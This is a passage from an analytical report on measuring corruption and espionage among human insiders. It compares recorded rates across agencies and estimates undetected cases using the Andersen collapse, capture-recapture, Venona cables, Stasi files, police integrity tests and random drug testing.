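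The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 26% of those who began in the 1980s and 18% of those who began since 1990. Herbig calls this heartening for counterespionage, but part of the decline would appear even if spies had become no easier to catch. Someone who began in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015, and someone who began in 1995 and was still undetected is not in the data. A fair comparison would follow each group for the same length of time after its members began spying.

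### Spies per resident

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, uses a different denominator, the population, to compare immigrants with native-born Americans. He counts 1,485 identified spies on US soil between 1990 and 2019. The yearly chance that a person committed such a crime and was identified was about 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and about 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people.

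The foreign-born figure implies an average of about 65 million foreign-born people a year, far more than lived in the United States, so the denominator may include visitors. If the denominator were the roughly 35 million foreign-born residents, the chance would be about 1 in 1.2 million.

Nowrasteh counts about 22 times as many spies as Herbig does among people who began spying after 1989, mainly because his definition is wider. More than half of his cases are violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and many of the Mexican-born offenders had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals. Most gun smugglers do not have access to an employer's secrets. His rate for native-born Americans is still less than a sixth of the rate for clearance holders, because almost no one in his denominator has access to classified information. Nowrasteh designed the estimate for immigration policy, and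 it is useful for that purpose, but it is not a rate of compromise among insiders.

### Why the rates differ so much

Placed side by side, the recorded rates span more than three orders of magnitude:

| Workforce | Event | Cases | Person-years | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS staff, fiscal 2012–2021 | Confirmed wilful access | 462 | about 881,000 | 5.2 |
| CBP staff, fiscal 2005–2012 | Arrest or indictment for corruption | 144 | 423,838 | 3.4 |
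| CBP staff, October 2004 to March 2018 | Arrest for corruption | 210 | about 754,000 | 2.8 |
| IRS staff, fiscal 2012–2021 | Case accepted for prosecution | 35 | about 881,000 | 0.4 |
| Clearance holders, 1947–2015 | Publicly known espionage | 138 | about 276 million | 0.005 |

Whether tax staff look better or worse than border officers depends on which event is counted. Their rate of confirmed violations is higher than CBP's rate of corruption arrests, but their rate of accepted prosecutions is about an eighth of CBP's arrest rate. The agencies also treat similar acts differently. CBP classes looking up personal associates in a database as a lesser administrative violation, while IRS managers generally have to propose dismissal for a comparable search.

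The recorded compromise rate is about 680 times as high for border officers as for clearance holders. Part of the gap arises because Herbig's file covers only espionage, whereas CBP's total includes theft and fraud. A clearance holder who takes a kickback on a contract or steals equipment is not in Herbig's file, so the overall compromise rate of clearance holders must be higher than 0.005, by an unknown amount.

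Opportunity accounts for another part of the gap. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* explains that the official total covers everyone eligible for access, including people who are "not in access". Of the 138 cleared spies, 95 had a top secret clearance. If 30% of clearance holders were cleared to that level, their rate was about 1.1 per million person-years, five times that of other holders. Mission-compromising corruption at the border, at 2.4 per 10,000, is about 200 times that rate, a smaller gap than for clearance holders as a whole.

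Offers probably differ even more. Drug traffickers seek out border officers, and an officer's decision to ignore one vehicle can be worth a lot of money to them. Most spies had to look for a buyer themselves. Of the 207 whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered and foreign intelligence services recruited only 57. But nobody has published how many officers or clearance holders refused an offer, so it is impossible to calculate the rate per approach, meaning the chance that a person gives in to a real offer or threat.

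Some indirect evidence suggests that the frequency of bribe offers affects corruption rates. According to HSToday, the 2015 advisory panel cited data indicating that corruption arrests per head at CBP "far exceed" those at other federal law enforcement agencies. The panel also found CBP's internal affairs office understaffed, so more vigorous investigation is unlikely to explain the difference. But faster hiring and weaker vetting could explain it as well as more frequent bribe offers could. Within CBP, 65% of the people arrested or indicted worked along the southwest border, where about 55% of officers and agents worked between fiscal 2006 and 2011. Their rate was roughly 1.5 times that of their colleagues elsewhere, a modest difference if smugglers make most of their offers there.

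Detection is the hardest part to measure. A corrupt officer has to deal repeatedly with smugglers, whom police may catch and persuade to testify, while a spy can copy a document and leave the original in place. If differences in detection and secrecy explained the full 680-fold gap, clearance holders would have committed espionage about 94,000 times since 1947, with only 138 cases becoming public. That is hard to believe, but a smaller difference in detection could still matter a great deal. A tenfold difference in detection and a twentyfold difference in offers would produce the remaining 200-fold gap, as would the reverse.

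## Estimating the cases nobody detected

An agency's own records cannot show how much wrongdoing it missed, so the gap between border officers and clearance holders remains partly unexplained. Researchers have estimated the share of offences detected in a few settings where outside information existed. In some, a sudden rise in scrutiny brought old offences to light. In others, two separate searches covered the same offences, or the files of the offenders' recruiters became readable decades later.

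### A sudden rise in scrutiny

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001, when a fraud scandal destroyed one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Andersen soon collapsed too, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed, as did journalists, the companies' own staff and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

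Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse as a natural experiment. They began by assuming that Andersen's clients and other companies had committed fraud equally often before the scandal. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every old fraud at the former Andersen clients, so that the share of those companies with a newly found fraud was the true share. Other companies had just as much fraud to find but received only ordinary scrutiny, so:

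normal detection probability = share of other companies with a fraud found ÷ share of ex-Andersen clients with a fraud found

The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so fear of the extra scrutiny that followed cannot have deterred this misconduct, whereas the IRS's access logs may have deterred browsing.

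Auditors exposed securities fraud at 7 of the 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and at 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.58%). Dividing 0.58 by 2.0 gives a detection probability of 0.29. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for three other measures of misconduct. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios they report:

| Misconduct | Ex-Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Detection probability |
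|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement actions over accounting by the SEC, the US financial regulator | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), pools restatements with the frauds that auditors exposed, because a suspicious new auditor is most likely to find those. They consider 0.47 and 0.52 too high. "All securities fraud" includes cases that a new auditor would probably not discover. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, fixed prices with its rival Christie's and did not tell shareholders that its revenue depended on the arrangement. The SEC also had little to gain from pursuing cases linked to an auditor that no longer existed.

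In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by a detection probability of 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% for all fraud, detected or not, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. That interval seems to reflect only the uncertainty in the detection probability. The estimate also mixes two measures, since the 3.4% covers all securities fraud and the 0.33 comes from accounting problems. Using the detection probability for securities fraud itself, 0.47, would give 7.2%.

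The estimate also changed as the work developed. An early draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) concluded that a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven (14%) was committing fraud. A later version (2021) put the figures at a third and 11%. The general picture is the same, but the estimates are not precise enough to rely on the difference between 10% and 14%.

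### How far the Andersen assumptions hold

If the two assumptions are wrong, the detection probability becomes:

normal detection probability = observed ratio × share of old frauds exposed at ex-Andersen clients × (fraud rate at Andersen's clients ÷ fraud rate elsewhere)

If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the old frauds at the former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.27 instead of 0.33. Full exposure is unlikely, partly because about a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner. Other companies also faced closer scrutiny after Enron, so their detection rate was probably higher than normal. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues present their figure for undetected fraud as a lower limit.

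The estimate of undetected fraud is a lower limit only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, and the scrutiny had exposed all of it, the normal detection rate would be 0.5. Between 1998 and 2000, detected misconduct was about equally common in both groups, but Andersen's clients could still have committed more fraud if a lax auditor left more of it hidden. Better evidence comes from scores that researchers use to estimate how likely a company is to be manipulating its published accounts, whether or not anyone has caught it. The scores are calculated from the accounts themselves, and Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies.

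Dyck and colleagues also compared the same two groups between 2004 and 2006, when the extra suspicion should have faded. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC actions and 1.12 for restatements, so the former Andersen clients no longer stood out. This suggests that the earlier scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them a few years early. The evidence is weaker for securities fraud, where the ratio was 0.63 based on only 53 cases. That result is compatible with both no difference between the groups and much of the original gap.

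Small numbers of cases affect the main results too. If auditors had exposed five frauds at former Andersen clients instead of seven, the 0.29 estimate would have been 0.41. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59. The restatement estimate, based on 168 cases, stays between 0.31 and 0.37 whichever industry Dyck and colleagues leave out.

"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies almost always settle these lawsuits before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. Dyck and colleagues filter the allegations, for example by excluding dismissed suits and settlements below $3 million. If a fifth of the remaining allegations were unfounded among both Andersen's former clients and other companies, the estimated detection probability would not change, but the estimated share of companies committing fraud would fall from 10% to 8%. If suspicion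 around Andersen led to extra unfounded allegations against its former clients, the estimated detection probability would be too low. Removing three of the 15 securities cases at those clients would raise it from 0.47 to 0.59.

### From companies to people

The 10% is the share of companies with a fraud under way, so it is a prevalence. The securities frauds in the data lasted about 1.9 years each. If undetected frauds last as long, about 5% of companies start one each year.

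That finding about companies still does not give a rate per person, which depends on how many people are counted at each company. Suppose two people take part in each fraud. If only five executives at each company are in a position to commit it, the rate among them is 200 per 10,000 person-years. If the denominator is a whole workforce of 10,000, the rate is 0.1 per 10,000 person-years, which is 2,000 times lower.

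The offence also differs from most compromises. Executives who inflate profits deceive investors, often to their company's short-term benefit, whereas a guardian who sells a key betrays the employer. Thousands of outsiders study public companies' accounts for a living, but nobody outside a chip factory studies its inspectors' approvals, so a detection probability of a third may be too high for compromised inspectors.

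An employer could copy the design by having new inspectors re-examine old approvals at a few sites. Choosing the sites at random would remove the doubt about whether they were alike. The method suits accounts, which companies keep for years, but it may not work for devices, because a tampered one may have left the factory the day an inspector passed it.

### Two detectors and their overlap

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of hidden offences if two detectors search the same population independently. Ecologists use the method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

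Suppose audits find 40 compromises and tips find 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. Tips found 12 of the 40 cases that auditors knew about, or 30%. If tips expose the same share of all cases, then the 30 cases they found are 30% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 of the 100 were missed. The combined detection probability is 0.58, so the analyst would multiply the number of known cases by about 1.7 to estimate the total.

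The calculation fails when both detectors find the easy cases. Imagine that there are really 200 compromises, of which 40 are careless and 160 careful. Audits catch 60% of the careless offenders and 10% of the careful ones. Tips catch 45% and 7.5%. The expected results are:

| Offenders | Number | Audits find | Tips find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Careful | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
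| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The lists are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, half the true number. Within each group the detectors work independently, but a case that auditors find is more likely to be a careless one, which tips are also likely to expose.

Detectors that are good at catching different kinds of cases cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose there are 50 thefts and 50 bribes. Audits catch 70% of the thefts and 10% of the bribes, while tips catch 10% of the thefts and 50% of the bribes. Audits again find 40 cases and tips 30, but only six appear on both lists. The formula gives 200, twice the true total.

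An analyst can show how much depends on independence by varying the odds ratio. This is the odds that a tip exposes a case auditors found, divided by the odds that a tip exposes a case auditors missed. With the original lists, the number of missed cases is 42 times the odds ratio:

| Odds ratio | Missed cases | Total | Combined detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 79 | 0.73 |
| 1 (independent) | 42 | 100 | 0.58 |
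| 2 | 84 | 142 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 210 | 268 | 0.22 |

Analysts can't tell from the two lists alone which row is right, so this is another identifiability problem. But they can at least ask how the detectors influence each other.

In most workplaces, tips and audits influence each other. A tip may prompt an audit, which puts one discovery on both lists and makes the overlap too large. Perhaps more often, a tip leads the employer to dismiss the offender before the next audit can find the case, which makes the overlap too small. The ACFE reports classify frauds by how they first came to light, which leaves no overlap to count. An agency with access logs could do better by having analysts search a past year's logs without seeing that year's tips, then comparing the cases they find with the tips.

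With three or more lists, an analyst can estimate some of the dependence between them. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser at the UK Home Office, used this approach to estimate the number of modern slavery victims. Police, local authorities, charities and other bodies had together identified 2,744 potential victims in 2013. From the overlaps between their lists, Silverman estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000, which means that these organisations knew of 21% to 27%. Because they refer victims to one another, his model had to estimate both the links between lists and the hidden total from the same small overlaps.

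There are usually far fewer insider cases than slavery victims, so the estimate depends mostly on chance. Suppose audits find three compromised guardians and tips find two. If one person is on both lists, the estimated total is six, but if nobody is, the formula divides by zero. More lists also can't reveal offenders whom every detector is certain to miss. Adding 300 such offenders to the earlier example would raise the true total from 100 to 400 without changing the lists.

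### The Venona cables

Employers of spies can rarely supply even one good list of them, but the service that recruits the spies has to keep track of them. In February 1943 the US Army began studying telegrams between Moscow and Soviet offices in the United States, in a project later codenamed Venona. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, encrypted its messages with pages of random numbers, a method that is unbreakable if each page is used only once. The Soviet manufacturer had reused some pages. This let American codebreakers begin reading parts of the KGB messages in 1946, and the project continued until 1980.

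In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) count 349 US citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence, according to the messages that codebreakers could read. US investigators identified fewer than half of them. Nearly 200 are still known only by a cover name, so the identified share is between about 43% and 50%.

Even that share overstates normal detection, because investigators had the spies' own communications. According to Haynes and Klehr, the cables identified most of the Soviet spies whom American counterintelligence uncovered between 1948 and the mid-1950s. If half of the roughly 150 people with known names would have been discovered without the cables, the normal detection rate would have been about 21%.

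Far fewer people went to court. Haynes and Klehr mention six people from the cables whom US prosecutors charged with espionage-related crimes: Judith Coplon, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, David Greenglass, Jack Soble and Robert Soblen. That is 1.7% of the 349. The list is not complete, but even twice as many would be only 3.4% of the 349 and about 8% of the people whom investigators identified.

The case of Theodore Hall, a physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, shows why so few spies faced trial. Decrypted Soviet cables exposed him, but he did not confess when the FBI questioned him. The government had no other direct evidence and would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages, so it never prosecuted him. Officials eased many others out of government or otherwise removed them from sensitive work. Anyone they removed without publicity would be missing from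 a file compiled from public sources, such as PERSEREC's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*.

### Agents in the unread messages

The 349 are also only some of the people who had covert ties. According to *Venona Story* (2019), a history by the NSA, the US agency that took over the project, codebreakers could read none of the KGB's New York traffic from 1939 to 1941. They could read 1.8% of the New York office's messages to Moscow from 1942, 15% from 1943 and 49% from 1944. For the Washington office, they could read 1.5% of the messages from 1945.

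These figures allow a rough calculation of how many agents the codebreakers missed. If each message had the same independent chance of being readable, the chance that an agent appears in none of the readable ones is:

chance of missing an agent = (1 − readable share)^(number of messages that mention the agent)

| New York messages | One mention | Three mentions | Ten mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 51% | 13% | 0.1% |
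| 1943 | 85% | 61% | 20% |
| 1942 | 98% | 95% | 83% |

The codebreakers would have noticed almost every agent who appeared often in the 1944 messages, but very few who were active only in 1942. According to NSA, most of the unidentified cover names in the New York messages appear three times or fewer. This suggests that many other agents appear only in messages nobody could read.

An analyst could go further by counting how many cover names appear exactly once and exactly twice. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower limit for the number that never appear:

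unseen names ≥ (names seen once)² ÷ (2 × names seen twice)

If 60 names appeared once and 40 twice, at least 45 more would be missing. The formula works like capture-recapture, except that one detector searches repeatedly. It suits Venona unusually well because, while most ways of catching spies are more likely to catch careless ones, whether a number page was reused had nothing to do with how careful an agent was.

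The count of 349 also includes some errors that inflate it. NSA describes the people in the messages as those the Soviet services claimed as assets or contacts, and an officer trying to impress headquarters may exaggerate. The KGB also gave cover names to public figures who had nothing to do with espionage. In one translation, analysts identified "Bumble-Bee" as the atomic spy David Greenglass, then corrected the note by hand to name the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann. Many of the real contacts had no access to secrets, so they were not insiders.

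Some were the kind of insider a safeguard depends on. Bill Weisband, who had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934, worked in the codebreakers' Russian section from 1945 until 1950. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, received summaries of the translations as part of his job. Lauchlin Currie, an assistant to President Roosevelt, warned the KGB that the FBI had begun investigating Gregory Silvermaster, whose spy ring then kept operating. All three were in a position to reduce the chance that other spies would be detected. A calculation that treats each spy's detection as independent does not account for this.

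### East German agents in West Germany

After East Germany and its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, collapsed, researchers gained access to many of the Stasi's records. At least 3,000 West Germans were secretly working for the Stasi in 1989, and at least 12,000 West Germans and West Berliners had done so since 1949, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the online archive of its records. The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, the HV A, ran 1,550 of the West German agents in 1989 and an estimated 6,000 over about 40 years, according to the same archive.

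These totals come from the recruiters' side, so they include agents whom West Germany never caught. The Stasi as a whole recruited about 300 people a year (12,000 ÷ 40). If recruitment was steady, its 3,000 active agents served an average of about ten years (3,000 ÷ 300), and the HV A figures give a similar result. Herbig's mean for exposed American spies was 4.2 years, and half of the frauds in the ACFE's 2026 survey lasted no more than 12 months.

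The ten-year average may be too high, because the Stasi was probably recruiting more people towards the end. The HV A's full-time staff grew from 430 in 1955 to 3,299 in 1989. If the whole ministry was recruiting 450 West Germans a year by the 1980s, the average falls to just under seven years. Either figure suggests that surveys of detected offenders greatly understate how long a well-run agent can stay in place.

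The same figures set an upper limit on how many agents West Germany can have detected. Of the 12,000 agents, 3,000 were still active in 1989, so at most 9,000, or 75%, can have been caught before then. The real share must be much lower, because agents also retired, lost interest, changed jobs or died. If a quarter of the 9,000 stopped because they were arrested, about 19% of all agents were caught. With an average career of ten years, only about a tenth of agents stopped in any year for any reason, so an agent's yearly chance of being caught cannot have averaged more than 10%.

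A better estimate would need the number of West Germans caught before 1990, counted by the same definition of an agent. That number should exclude prosecutions after 1990, because investigators by then had East German records and help from former Stasi officers. Those later cases are weak evidence of how well West Germany could find spies on its own.

The 12,000 includes undetected agents, so it also gives a rare estimate of an underlying rate, though for a whole country. If West Germany had an average of 25 million workers over the 40 years, 300 new agents a year amount to about 0.12 per 10,000 person-years. That is more than 20 times the recorded rate of espionage among US clearance holders, even though most of the 25 million had no secrets to sell. The Stasi had unusual advantages, including a shared language and millions of families with relatives on both sides of the border. Some of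 its agents informed on private individuals or political groups rather than betraying an employer.

Some gaps in the surviving Stasi records matter more than others. Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011) reports a talk by the Stasi researcher Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who explained that the card files lack every surname beginning with La, Le or Li. This does little harm to an estimate, because a surname's first letters have nothing to do with spying and an analyst can scale up the total. The records also end before the Stasi did, which is a bigger problem because the missing newest recruits may have differed from earlier ones.

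The files also list people who were never agents. East German border guards copied the passports of ordinary West German visitors, and the Stasi used the details to forge identity papers for its couriers. The visitors were recorded in the card files without their knowledge. An analyst who counted every card would overstate the number of agents. The analyst would also understate the probability of detection, because West Germany had no reason to catch these visitors.

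### Where Cold War agents differ from a modern guardian

Many of the Americans in the Venona cables belonged to the Communist Party and spied because they believed in its cause, in some cases while the Soviet Union was a wartime ally. The party gave the KGB a supply of sympathetic recruits, and no comparable organisation now exists inside chip companies or AI laboratories. Security was also weak, as President Truman did not order comprehensive vetting of government employees until March 1947, after most of the messages had been sent. An employer that vets its guardians and logs their actions should detect more than the US government did in 1944.

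On the other hand, trained intelligence officers chose these agents, arranged their meetings and taught them how to avoid surveillance. A state that wanted to corrupt a guardian would do the same. The detection shares from Venona and East Germany are therefore more relevant than the Andersen figure to a guardian working for a state, and less relevant to one who steals alone.

The recruiters' files might also hold data that no employer can supply, because an intelligence service usually records the outcome of each approach, including refusals. A researcher with a complete set of these reports could directly calculate how often approaches succeed, at least among the people whom recruiters thought likely to agree.

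### Multipliers and the counts they apply to

Dividing the estimated total by the number of known cases gives a multiplier for each setting:

| Setting | Known cases | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Large US public companies | Securities frauds that came to light | About 3 (2.2 to 4.1) |
| Modern slavery in the UK, 2013 | Potential victims on at least one list | 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Soviet contacts in readable cables | People whom investigators identified | 2.0 to 2.3 |
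| Soviet contacts in readable cables | People whom prosecutors charged | About 29 to 58 |
| West Germans working for the Stasi | Agents caught before 1990 | At least 1.3 |

The Venona multipliers are based only on the messages that codebreakers could read, so the true multipliers must be higher. The two also differ by a factor of more than 12 for the same group of people, because one starts from names in a secret investigation and the other from court cases. Multiplying a tally of internal investigations by 29 would correct for people whom secrecy kept out of court, though that tally already includes them, while multiplying a tally of convictions by 2 would miss most of the hidden cases.

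Each method also depends on a different kind of trace. New auditors need accounts to re-examine, and capture-recapture requires every offender to have some chance of appearing on each list. Archives reveal insiders only if their recruiter kept written records and later lost control of them. An inspector who takes cash from one smuggler to let one device through may leave no record or witness, and would then be missing from all of these estimates.

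## Integrity tests, random screening and confidential surveys

A bribe that leaves no record is hard to detect afterwards. An employer can instead stage a temptation and watch what its staff do, or ask them about their conduct in a way that protects anyone who confesses. It can then calculate a rate, because it knows how many people it tested or asked.

### Staged temptations in the New York police

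In an integrity test, investigators give an employee an opportunity to break the rules and secretly watch what happens. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used such tests since the 1970s. They became a main tool of its Internal Affairs Bureau when the department rebuilt the bureau in 1993 after a corruption scandal. *Preventing Police Corruption* (Newham, 2003) reports two examples described by the bureau's chief, Charles Campisi. In a simple test, the bureau stages a car accident and leaves an officer to list the contents of the car, which include money or drugs and a hidden camera. In a more elaborate one, two undercover officers rent an apartment for several weeks, pose as a married couple and stage repeated quarrels until the officer under suspicion is alone in a room with cash.

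The bureau uses elaborate tests like this for "targeted" testing of officers it already suspects. Its "random" tests are open to whichever officer turns up. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the random programme in 1996, and *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, a review from the anti-corruption research centre U4, gives KPMG's results for both kinds of test. The 355 random tests involved 762 officers. None committed a crime, but there were seven procedural failures. The 45 targeted tests produced 12 criminal failures and one procedural failure.

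Officers failed 12 of 45 tests, or 27%, although with so few tests the true rate could be from 16% to 41%. This rate applies only to officers the bureau already had evidence against, so it mainly shows that the bureau chose its suspects well.

The random tests come closer to measuring the honesty of the whole force. None of the 355 tests led to a crime, which rules out a failure rate much above 0.8%, provided that every test was a real temptation. If the true rate were 0.8%, a run of 355 clean tests would still happen about 5% of the time.

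Many were not. According to DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a guide from a Geneva centre for police and military reform, reviewers examined 40 of the random tests and found that in 15 the officers did not seem to notice the bait. Some never left their patrol car. In the first half of 1996, an officer was alone in only 18% of random tests, compared with 67% of targeted ones, and few people would steal in front of a colleague who might report them. Leaving out the weak tests raises the upper limit considerably:

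| Random tests included | Number | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 355 | 0.8% |
| Officer noticed the bait | about 222 | 1.3% |
| Officer noticed the bait and was alone | about 40 | 7.2% |

The last two rows are based on the assumptions that the 40 reviewed tests were typical and that lone officers noticed the bait as often as others did. If both are true, the clean record is compatible with one officer in 14 stealing when alone.

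The tests were also not entirely random. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001), from the city body that monitors the NYPD's anti-corruption work, notes that the bureau often ran them in places where it had some sign of a problem. Campisi gave the example of a hospital where complaints of theft had clustered, so an undercover officer dressed as a nurse handed a passing policeman a bag containing cash. Testing in such places should produce a higher failure rate than testing across the whole force, which makes the lack of failures in 1996 somewhat more reassuring.

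### Officers who recognise the test

An officer who suspects that an encounter is a test will pass it. Campisi said that most officers quickly suspect a stranger who hands them a "lost wallet" full of money. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption reviewed tests from 1998 and 1999 and found that the random scenarios had become too routine, so officers might recognise them. The department replied that its tests were realistic, and that even tests that are easy to spot deter misconduct.

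The department may be right about deterrence, because an officer who suspects that every lost wallet is a test will also hand in the ones that aren't. But that suspicion makes the failure rate too low to be an accurate measure of honesty. Researchers at Columbia University asked NYPD officers how many tests the bureau ran each year, and the officers generally guessed about 6,000. Campisi put the true number at about 1,000. With 55,000 officers and two officers in each test, the average officer would be tested less than once in 25 years, but the officers' guess implies a test every four or five years.

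The number of tests is uncertain. Campisi described 12 or 13 criminal failures a year, 23 to 30 administrative failures and six or seven failures by supervisors, or 41 to 50 in total. DCAF reports a similar number for 2002, 54 failures, but from only 486 tests. The two accounts would be consistent if Campisi was counting officers instead of tests, since the random tests in the 1996 review involved about two officers each.

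By Campisi's figures, about 1.3% of tests ended in a crime. If the 54 failures in 2002 had the same mix of criminal and lesser failures, that year's share would be about 3%. Both percentages combine random and targeted tests, and the targeted ones may account for nearly all the crimes. In the 1996 review, 45 targeted tests produced as many criminal failures as Campisi reported for a whole year.

### Tests in other countries

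Failure rates elsewhere also depend mostly on whom the investigators choose:

| Programme | Tests | How investigators chose the subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1996 review | 355 | Random | No criminal failures |
| New York, 1996 review | 45 | Targeted | 27% of tests ended in a criminal failure |
| New South Wales, 1996–1999 | 90 | Targeted | 37% of tests failed |
| Romania, 2007–2010 | 118 | Both | 28% of 136 people failed |
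| Romania, 2011–2013 | 206 | Both | 16% of 239 people failed |
| Hungary, about ten years | 8,830 | Suspicion or a high-risk job | 1.6% of tests led to proceedings |

The Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing* gives a fuller breakdown for New South Wales. Police there failed 37% of the tests and passed 27%, and the remaining 36% were inconclusive, abandoned or sent for further investigation. Counting only the tests with a clear result, the failure rate rises to 58%. Comparing programmes properly therefore requires knowing how each one counts tests without a clear result.

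Romania's failure rate fell because investigators tested over 100 more people in the later period, while the number who failed stayed at about 38. The U4 review relays a suggestion that the falling rate may show that the tests deterred corruption. But if the extra tests went to staff under less suspicion, the rate would have dropped even if nobody had become more honest.

Hungary's protective service ran only 278 integrity tests in 2022, far fewer than its average of nearly 900 a year, and 13 of them (4.7%) led to prosecutions. Investigators may have chosen their subjects more carefully that year. Most Hungarian tests involve junior staff, particularly border and traffic police. Some traffic officers reportedly adapted by demanding bribes from foreign drivers, who were less likely to be working undercover.

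Random tests of whole police forces remain rare. *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* (Prenzler and Ronken, 2001) found that legal, ethical and practical concerns had kept Australian forces from adopting any random tests other than those for drugs and alcohol.

### The rate per approach

An integrity test is the nearest an employer can get to measuring the rate per approach, the chance that a person gives in to a real offer or threat. It does not measure the yearly rate of compromise. That also depends on how often people receive approaches, and on how many need no approach because they go looking for a buyer or act out of conviction or grievance:

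underlying rate = approaches per person-year × rate per approach + self-started compromises per person-year

Suppose 1% of guardians would accept a bribe and none would act without being offered one. The underlying rate of compromise is then 1 per 10,000 person-years if one guardian in 100 receives an offer each year, and 100 per 10,000 if every guardian does. A perfect integrity test would give a result of 1% in both cases.

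The formula also shows why a yearly rate reveals little about how honest people are under pressure. The recorded corruption rate among US border staff, 3.4 per 10,000, could mean that one in 150 received an offer each year and 5% accepted. It could equally mean that one in 30 received an offer and 1% accepted. These staff would be five times as honest in the second case. (Both versions ignore undetected and self-started corruption.)

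Reports of refused bribes would help separate the two. Moldova introduced integrity tests across its public institutions in August 2014, along with training in how to respond to a bribe offer. Officials had reported 18 offers or other attempts at undue influence in the first seven and a half months of that year. According to U4, they reported 158 in the remaining four and a half months, about 15 times as many per month. The customs service made 59 of the year's reports, more than any other institution. Real offers are unlikely to have risen fifteenfold just as testing began, so officials had probably not been reporting most of them. Some of the later offers may also have come from the testers.

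Staged offers differ from real ones in ways that make the measured rate too low. Investigators are limited in how strong they can make the temptation, because a court may reject evidence against someone they induced to commit a crime. Australian officials told a parliamentary inquiry that a test must give its subject an equal chance to pass or fail. A typical test uses a wallet of cash or goods at a fake burglary, whereas a state that wants a signing key could offer a technician several years' pay. The state could also spend months finding and befriending the employee with the largest debts, while a random test falls mostly on people no recruiter would have picked. Integrity tests provide no evidence on coercion, because no employer could ethically threaten an employee's child.

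Security companies sometimes publish polls in which a large share of office workers say they would sell a password or company data. At most, these polls show how people respond to a hypothetical offer, so they are no substitute for evidence of what insiders actually do. Respondents risk nothing by saying yes, and the company that pays for the poll sells protection against insider threats.

An employer with few guardians can learn very little from its own tests. If all six guardians in a small team refuse a staged bribe, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 39% per approach, by the same 95% standard used for the New York tests. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row, and the guardians would presumably start telling each other about the offers long before then.

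### Random drug tests of nuclear staff

US nuclear plant operators test their staff for drugs and alcohol, partly at random. Federal rules in eCFR's *Fitness-for-duty program performance data* require each operator to report its testing rate, its results and any detected attempts to cheat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2014* gives separate positive rates for tests before someone gains access, random tests and tests prompted by suspicion. Operators with no positive results must also report, whereas employers with no cases don't have to report to CERT's file or the ACFE surveys.

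The positive rate for random tests in this industry has long been well under 1%. For-cause tests, which are prompted by suspicion, are positive far more often. In the general US workforce, 33.1% of them were positive in 2024, according to EHS Today's *Fentanyl Positivity Is 7 Times Higher in Random Tests vs. Pre-Employment Screening*.

The for-cause figure is not a valid estimate of the share of workers who take drugs. In a hypothetical plant, 20 of the 1,000 staff use drugs. Supervisors suspect 12 people, and four of them test positive. A third of the for-cause tests are positive, but the other 16 users go undetected. If the plant instead tests 500 people chosen at random, about ten will test positive, or 2%, which is the true share for the whole plant. Random selection doesn't depend on supervisors' suspicions, so a popular or careful employee is as likely to be tested as anyone else.

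Surprise also matters, because job applicants know that a test is coming and can stop taking drugs beforehand. EHS Today reports that fentanyl appeared seven times as often in random tests as in pre-employment ones. The gap may be partly because employers who test at random tend to be in different industries from those who test only applicants. Still, the gap suggests that an employer who reviews guardians on a fixed date every five years would miss problems that an unannounced check would find.

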